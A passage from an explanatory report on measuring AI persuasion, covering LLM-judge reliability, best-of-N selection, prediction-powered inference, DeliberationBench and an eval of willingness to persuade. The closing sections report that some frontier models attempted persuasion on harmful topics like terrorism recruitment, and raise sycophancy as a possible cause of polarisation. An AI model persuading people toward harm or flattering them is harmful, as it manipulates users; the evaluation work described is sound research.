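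An agreement of 0.31 is higher than the reliability of 0.1 assumed earlier for one reader's shift in attitude. The labels have seven levels, like the scale readers used to rate their support, so some of the agreement may reflect which claims were popular rather than which arguments persuaded readers.

A judge that passes may still fail to represent some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew ratings from the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

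Passing the test also means little when the annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators, such as poor guesses about which messages change minds.

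### Choosing the best text within a topic

A judge for persuasion should therefore also have to rank messages within each topic by their measured effects. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why an overall correlation isn't enough. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data.

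The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much the judge helped in choosing the best of the four answers:

recovery = (average quality of judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of best answers − average quality of random choices)

GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

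Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and GPT-5's scores often reflected this difference. That raised the overall correlation but didn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. When each prompt's average was subtracted from its scores, the correlation was 0.27.

The same thing could easily happen with persuasion. People may be more open to argument about space ethics than about abortion. If a judge gave every argument about space ethics a higher score, its scores could correlate well with attitude change overall, even if it couldn't tell which of two arguments about space ethics was more persuasive.

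The judge's scoring format was part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. On 7,000 pairs, asking directly which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg's results also concern general answer quality rather than persuasiveness. On ChangeMyView, position bias kept direct comparison from helping.

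A fair test for a persuasion judge would use several topics with many messages each, and measure every message's effect in large randomised experiments. Within each topic, the judge should predict these effects better than a simple rule such as choosing the longest message.

### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

A judge that can't replace people might still reduce the number of people needed. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct the average of a large number of model scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic version:

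estimate = average judge score − average of (judge score − human score)

The first average covers texts that only the judge scored, and the second covers texts with both scores. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 conversations and predicts an average attitude change of 6 points. In another 500 conversations, researchers also measure participants' attitudes. The judge predicts an average change of 6.5 points for these conversations, but the measured average is 4, so the judge overestimates by 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 from 6 gives a corrected estimate of 3.5 points, which researchers can then compare with the control group's average change.

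The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the conversations with human measurements are a random sample of the kind of conversation being judged. If researchers measured attitudes only in friendly conversations, the correction would not remove the judge's error in hostile ones.

How much the judge helps depends on how well its scores track the human ones. Researchers can multiply the judge's scores by a weight, which is small when the judge is weak. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judge scores:

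variance of estimate = (variance with people alone) × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human measurements. This is the same saving that a baseline measure provides.

| Correlation with human measurements | Largest fall in variance | 1,000 people are worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,040 people |
| 0.47 | 22% | 1,280 people |
| 0.63 | 40% | 1,670 people |
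| 0.8 | 64% | 2,780 people |

At a correlation of 0.2, ten thousand judge scores help at most as much as adding 40 people per thousand. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). It estimates that judge scores at that level multiply the effective number of human labels by about 1.5.

A weak judge can make the estimate worse. Without a weight, and if judge and human scores have equal variance, the formula's last factor becomes 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the variance is 60% higher than with human scores alone.

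The judge also has to add predictive information beyond the baseline, since a participant's first rating already predicts the second well. The relevant correlation is between the judge's scores and the part of the outcome that the baseline doesn't explain.

Adding more judges may not help much either, because they share errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes.

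### Measuring whether influence is beneficial

A model can get the same persuasion score for correcting a misunderstanding as for creating one. DeliberationBench uses deliberative polls to tell the two apart. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss the issue in small groups, and question experts who disagree. They state their views before and after. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this process as a fair way to change minds.

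The team took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate and chatbots. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

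The average changes across proposals were positively associated with those in the polls, for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association. *DeliberationBench* interprets this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial.

However, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with models did not. Views also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the control group wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Sycophancy could explain this, since a model that agrees with everyone would move people apart, but the team didn't test that.

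The six models had similar effects on attitudes, even though participants found some much more compelling and enjoyable than others. GPT-5 got some of the lowest ratings. A benchmark based on those ratings would not have ranked the models by their influence.

Matching a deliberative poll is only a rough sign of good influence. A model could move people in the same direction for bad reasons, or in a different direction because it had better information than the poll's participants. The polls also reflect choices about which experts and facts to include, and they go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. The team warns developers not to train models to match the polls.

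### Measuring willingness to persuade

Some topics are too dangerous for experiments with people. For example, no ethics board should approve a study of how well a model recruits participants for terrorism. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which instead measures whether a model attempts to persuade on such topics.

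The evaluation covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user played by another model. A third model reads the tested model's messages and decides whether they contain an attempt to persuade. An LLM judge is much better suited to this task than to predicting whether the attempt would work, because the answer depends on the text itself. Simulating the user also matters little, because the researchers don't measure the user's attitude.

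In August 2025, many leading models attempted persuasion on harmful topics. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. Kowal and colleagues' *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, up from 35% of the time for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

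These rates depend on the prompt and settings. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the task as research and the other telling the model to try its hardest. With more reasoning, the rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. As with persuasiveness, a developer should test several prompts and settings before treating a low rate as reassuring.

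A model may be willing to persuade people but not be good at it, or be good at it but refuse. For a dangerous topic, a safety team can combine the model's willingness to argue on that topic with its measured persuasive effect on ordinary issues, but the team has to assume that people would respond similarly to both kinds of argument.
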